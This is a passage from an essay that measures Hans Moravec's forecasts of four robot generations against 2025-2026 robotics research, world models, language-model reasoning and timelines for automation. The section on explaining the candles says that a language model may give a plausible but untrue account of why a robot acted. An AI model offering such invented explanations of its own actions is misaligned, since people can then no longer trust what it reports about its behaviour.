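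Robots also have difficulty finding their way around, which even a simple chore such as dusting or delivering a package requires. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He had also seen no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a package from a van to the inside of a front door. In a passage that Hiltzik quoted in the *Los Angeles Times*, Brooks observed that children of three or four can walk through an unfamiliar, cluttered house without damaging it.

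The first generation did not arrive by either of Moravec's dates, 2010 or 2020. Specialized machines do several of its jobs, and person-sized robot bodies exist, but no robot can yet be given almost any simple chore and do it on its own for six months. Moravec may still be right about the robots' shape. In 1991 he expected the first universal robots to have wheels, because legs used too much power. Brooks now expects successful humanoid robots to have wheels instead of feet and still be called humanoids.

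### The robot that bangs its elbow

Moravec did not expect the first generation to learn from its mistakes. In 1991 he gave the example of a robot that chops beef for Stroganoff and keeps banging its elbow on a kitchen cabinet. The owner of a first-generation robot would have to find it another place to work or beg the software company for a fix. A second-generation robot would solve the problem by itself.

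A first-generation program is a fixed list of steps: A, then B, then C. In a second-generation program, each step has alternatives, so that A1 might be chopping with the right hand and A2 chopping with the left. Each alternative has a weight that sets how strongly the robot prefers it. Separate programs detect trouble, such as a collision, and reduce the weights of whatever the robot has just chosen. Others detect good results, such as a job finished quickly or a full battery, and raise them. Suppose the right hand starts with a weight of 10 and the left with 8, and the right hand loses 1 each time the robot bangs its elbow. After three bangs the right hand is down to 7, and the robot switches to the left.

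By 1999 Moravec was calling these watching programs "conditioning modules". They are a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which rewarded actions become more likely and penalized ones less likely. If the word "good" triggered a reward and "bad" a penalty, an owner could slowly train the robot to do new tasks, as one trains a small animal. Moravec thought each robot's set of modules and its home would together give it a distinct character.

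### Training in the factory

Robots now learn differently, though Moravec described much of the current method in another paper. A modern control system is usually a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It converts camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Programmers don't write out the alternatives for each step. The company trains the network on demonstrations, many of which people record by operating a robot remotely, and then copies it to every machine.

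In 1998 Moravec pointed out that animals have to learn individually, whereas one robot's learning can be copied to another. He imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in the robot, learning from large sets of examples under human supervision. The company would then copy the results into huge numbers of robots with modest processors. He based the idea on speech recognition, where Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II had learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers, whom the researchers recruited with pizza and ice cream. Robot companies have to pay operators to produce their examples, which is slower and more expensive.

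Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong examples. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, but that companies train robots mainly on what cameras can record. If he is right, more demonstrations of the same kind will not produce capable hands, however large the factory computer. Touch sensors like those in NEO's new hands could supply some of the missing data.

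A robot that learns only from demonstrations also cannot discover which of its own habits cause trouble. Reinforcement learning can fill that gap. Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, tested this in November 2025 with a method called Recap. Its researchers started with a network that had learned from demonstrations, and had robots fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso on a professional machine. A robot lost a point for each moment it spent on a job and took a large penalty for failing. A second network learned to predict the remaining score at any stage of a job, in effect predicting how much longer the robot would need.

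The researchers used those predictions to label each action. An action was good if it left the robot nearer to finishing than expected, and bad if it set the robot back. People also took over the controls to correct mistakes, and the researchers labeled those corrections good. They then retrained the control network on all of this experience and instructed it to produce only good actions. On some of the hardest jobs, the robots completed more than twice as many per hour as before and failed about half as often. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Those runs are impressive for a research system, but Moravec's six-month standard is several hundred times as long as the espresso run.

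The scoring closely resembles Moravec's, which also rewarded speed and penalized failure. The main addition is the prediction network. Moravec's modules reduced the weights of whatever the robot had done most recently, but a bad grip on a shirt may not spoil the fold until a minute later. Recap can identify the grip as the mistake because the network's estimate of the time left to finish rises as soon as the robot grips the shirt badly.

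Learning has therefore arrived earlier in the sequence than Moravec forecast. He expected companies to sell robots with hand-written chore programs for about ten years before adding machines that learned on the job. Hand-written programs never became good enough to handle laundry or clutter, so developers are using learning to build the first generation's basic skills. Learning works in 2026, between his original and revised dates for the second generation, but nobody yet has the general chore robot he expected to come first.

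A mouse also goes on learning every day of its life. Brooks predicted in 2018 that no AI system would have that kind of ongoing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, and he still counts the question as open. Recap improves robots in rounds. The robots collect experience, the researchers retrain the network, and the robots try again. A company can copy each improvement to every robot it has sold, which is much faster than letting each one learn alone. But if a robot keeps banging its elbow on a family's cabinet, the family still has to wait for the software company to fix the problem.

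## The last two generations, robots that imagine and robots that reason

In his 1991 essay, Moravec gave the third-generation robot a program that simulates its surroundings and its own movements. Before cooking the Stroganoff, the robot would make it many times in a simulated kitchen. Each time its simulated elbow hit the simulated cabinet, the program would adjust the robot's preferences just as a real collision would, so the robot would learn to chop with the other hand before it picked up a real knife. After the meal, it could replay what it had done and try variations.

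A simpler program would score each rehearsal by how close it came to completing the task. Using these scores, the robot might even invent some of its own programs.

### What the simulator had to know

In an October 1997 interview with NOVA, Moravec explained that an exact physical simulation would take too much computing even for a third-generation robot. He planned to use "folk physics" instead, meaning rules of thumb for every kind of object the robot was likely to encounter. On entering a room, the robot would list what it saw and look up how each thing behaves. For example, an egg needs a gentle grip, while a knife needs a firmer one so that its weight doesn't pull it out of the robot's hand.

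By 1999 Moravec had divided this knowledge into three parts. The physical part covers an object's shape, weight, strength and texture, and how to handle it. The cultural part covers the object's name, value, purpose and proper place. The psychological part covers the goals, beliefs, feelings and preferences of people and other robots. He expected thousands of programmers to work on the simulator, along with robots sent out to gather experience.

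With all three parts, a robot could explain itself. In Moravec's example, someone asks the robot why there are candles on the table. It consults its simulation of the house, its owner and itself, and answers that it put them there to please its owner, who likes eating by candlelight. In the NOVA interview, the robot stays out of a room because Bob is in there, upset, and its moving around would irritate him. Moravec thought this was a kind of consciousness, though a very literal one. Like a monkey, the robot would think only about particular things in particular places.

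### Rehearsal on real robots

Engineers now use simulation in two main ways. They can build a virtual copy of a workplace and train a robot's software in it before the robot starts work. Or they can train a world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after an action, and have the robot use its predictions while working. The world model is closer to Moravec's simulator, although engineers don't write its rules of thumb.

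Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then taught it the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. They tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings, giving each arm a picture of the goal. The software generated hundreds of possible movements, predicted the outcome of each, and searched for the one that would bring the scene closest to the picture. After each movement, it checked the scene again and repeated the search.

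The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials, and a box in 65 percent, with ten trials per object in each laboratory. They also had two pictures of intermediate stages to work from. Planning took 16 seconds per action, so an 18-action job required nearly five minutes of computing. It ran on a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which has a top speed of roughly 80 million MIPS by the conversion used for Thor. Moravec had allowed the monkey-level robot 5 million, which was much too low for this method of rehearsal.

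Faster chips would not solve the whole problem. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how far ahead such predictions are useful, mostly on simulated tasks. When a world model predicted five steps ahead, it could reliably pick out good actions only for goals five to ten steps away, but the tasks took an expert 16 to 53 steps. With the finished task as the goal, planning entirely in the world model succeeded in 23 percent of episodes, and checking the real scene along the way raised this to 30 percent. Intermediate goals from an expert raised it to 76 percent.

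The researchers then replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. Success still fell from 92 percent to 41 percent when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty. Their planner scored each action by how close it brought the scene to the target, but a good action may lead away from the target at first, as when a gripper has to move around an object before grasping it. A robot with distant goals therefore needs a better way to score actions, even if its predictions are perfect. Moravec had assumed that a simple program could do this scoring.

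Robots can generate the intermediate goals themselves. In *PILOT* (2026), a world model planning directly toward a picture of the finished job completed none of its trials on a real robot. With predicted pictures of the intermediate stages, it completed 55 percent, compared with 13.8 percent for a trained control network alone.

A language model can also propose plans for other networks to test. In *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, proposed three plans for moving colored blocks. A world model predicted the result of each plan, and another network checked whether that result would meet the goal. The researchers trained both networks entirely in a virtual copy of the workspace. The robot arm succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts, compared with 32 when it simply followed GPT-4o's first plan.

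Rehearsal probably contributed less than those totals suggest. GPT-4o's first plan was already correct in 56 of the 60 attempts, so better planning could have rescued at most four. Most of the difference came from fewer fumbled grasps and placements, although both versions used the same basic movements. Checking the plans may have led the robot to choose ones that were easier to carry out. But the robot could not have used rehearsal to predict a fumble or a collision with its elbow, because the virtual workspace left out the arm.

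*World Action Planner* (2026) comes closer to Moravec's example. Its researchers adjusted a world model using recordings of a real robot's ten failed attempts to put a can in a basket. The model then correctly predicted that a can would catch on the basket's rim, even when that can was not in the recordings. It could also predict a successful placement, though it had not been trained on any by this robot. The robot's real mistakes improved the simulation in which it would plan its next attempt, as Moravec had proposed. But the best of these systems still fail at a sixth or more of their tasks with blocks, cups and bowls, so they are a long way from cooking a meal.

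### Who could explain the candles

Laboratory robots therefore have the physical part of Moravec's simulator, in a form that works for short, simple jobs. The cultural part exists mainly in language models, which contain information about what candles are for and where people keep them. These models also have much of the psychological part. They can suggest that Bob wants to be left alone if somebody describes his behavior to them.

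A robot that combines these programs could give Moravec's answer about the candles, but the answer might not be true. In *Robots Among Us*, his June 1999 draft of the *Scientific American* article, the robot would "honestly reply" because its explanation would come from the same simulation that had led it to fetch the candles. A language model, however, can produce a plausible reason for an action that a separate control network selected. Robots can more easily give an honest account of a movement. The humanoid in *WB-RSI* (2026) discards any action that matches a recorded failure and previews the rest in a world model, so its records could show why it rejected a particular grasp, but not why anyone wanted candles.

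### Why Moravec put reasoning last

The fourth generation would combine a third-generation robot with a powerful reasoning program. Moravec told NOVA that a third-generation robot would have to work out separately that it should not turn over this glass, this jar or this pitcher. A fourth-generation robot, he said, would try a few cases in its simulator and conclude that liquid spills from any open container turned upside down.

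In 1991 Moravec expected the conventional AI industry to perfect reasoning while roboticists built machines with the abilities of increasingly complex animals. The two could not be combined until later because reasoning programs needed small amounts of clear information, and camera data was too bulky and noisy. A good simulator would turn that data into simple statements, such as that a knife is on the countertop.

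He also made a more philosophical argument in *Robots Among Us*, but not in the printed article. He wrote that the symbols in a reasoning program are meaningless unless a person interprets them. For example, a medical program needs someone to enter the patient's symptoms and carry out the treatment. In 1991 he had joked that such a program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. The simulator would connect symbols to the world by turning what the robot saw into statements and the robot's conclusions into actions.

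### A proof without a robot

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's language model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

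Claude did this without a robot body or anything like Moravec's simulator, but the proof is weak evidence against his argument about symbols, because prime numbers are not physical objects and Lean can reject a false step without sensor data. Moravec also credited disembodied programs with mathematical talent. In 1998 he described EQP, a program that had run for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. He reported that the proof gave mathematicians who examined it an impression of creativity and intelligence.

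The broken bicycle is a better test. A language model will suggest looking at the chain, and it can say what happens when someone turns a pitcher upside down. It learned most of this from text, and Moravec underestimated how much a program could learn about the physical world that way. GPT-4o's 56 correct plans for the blocks are further evidence, since it produced them before any simulator had checked them.

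His practical point has held up better. Many language models now accept photographs, so a person no longer has to describe everything in words, but somebody still has to carry out the treatment or fix the bicycle.

### Did the order fail?

In his 1999 schedule, Moravec put reasoning last, thirty years after the chore robot. By late 2026, machines could reason at expert level and world models were guiding robots through short laboratory tasks, but the chore robot did not yet exist. If each generation marks when machines gain a mental ability, Moravec got the order wrong.

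A good defense of Moravec is that his schedule was for robots and that he had always considered reasoning the easier part. In the 1991 essay he wrote that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". He argued that sight and movement had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and rational thought for perhaps less than a hundred thousand. He expected the reasoning programs of forty years later, or about 2031, to be "quite superhuman", even before anyone joined them to a robot. The Riemann proof arrived about five years before that date.

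The 1998 paper supports it too. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a rising flood. The flood had already covered the lowlands, arithmetic and rote memorization, and had just reached the foothills, theorem proving and chess. The peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, and he expected the flood to cover them within another half century, by about 2048. This order implies that a machine should be able to prove famous theorems well before it can clear a table.

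The defense works for mathematics but not for common sense. In 1991 Moravec grouped common-sense knowledge with perception and movement as things at which computers were a million times worse than people. He expected robots to acquire it gradually through the simulator. Language models acquired much of it without robots, along with the ability to generalize, which he had expected only from the fourth generation.

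Moravec's map also puts social interaction in the wrong place. He told NOVA that robots would probably catch up with people last in this area, and in 1998 he wrote that machines able to talk intelligently on any subject would come once the highest peaks were under water. Language models can already discuss almost any subject, while robots still struggle with hand-eye coordination. Moravec also had in mind judging people's intentions in person, where machines still fall short, but written conversation came far sooner than his map implies.

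Moravec was right that reasoning would be easier to automate than dexterity, but he was wrong to think that a machine needed a robot's experience of the world before it could reason about everyday life. Developers are now carrying out the merger he forecast in the reverse order. *World Action Planner*, for instance, starts with a general-purpose model that processes images and language, then adds a world model and the robot's standard controller.

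### Is 2040 early or late?

Moravec's date was for a machine that could do both intellectual and physical work. In 1999 he was sure that fourth-generation robots, once properly educated, would outperform people in any area, "intellectual or physical". He allowed more time in the abstract of his October 2000 talk, where he wrote that by mid-century no human task of either kind should be beyond automation.

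For intellectual work, 2040 now looks late. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, updated its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. The project has defined that milestone in terms of cognitive tasks, so a system could reach it without being able to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

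In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a forecast closer to Moravec's. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Taken literally, full automation includes plumbing and nursing as well as office work. Erdil is also more cautious than the AI Futures Project about the near term, giving about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

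Much depends on how far AI researchers could speed up robotics. They could write control software and improve world models quickly, but somebody would still have to build new hands, test them on real objects and manufacture them in large numbers. If Brooks is right that robots' dexterity will still be pathetic after 2036, those steps would have to go very fast to meet Moravec's date of 2040. For physical work, that date is a reasonable guess, but it could easily prove too early. Moravec's 2003 article implied a date of about 2053, which is more than a decade after Erdil's median and now looks less plausible than 2040.
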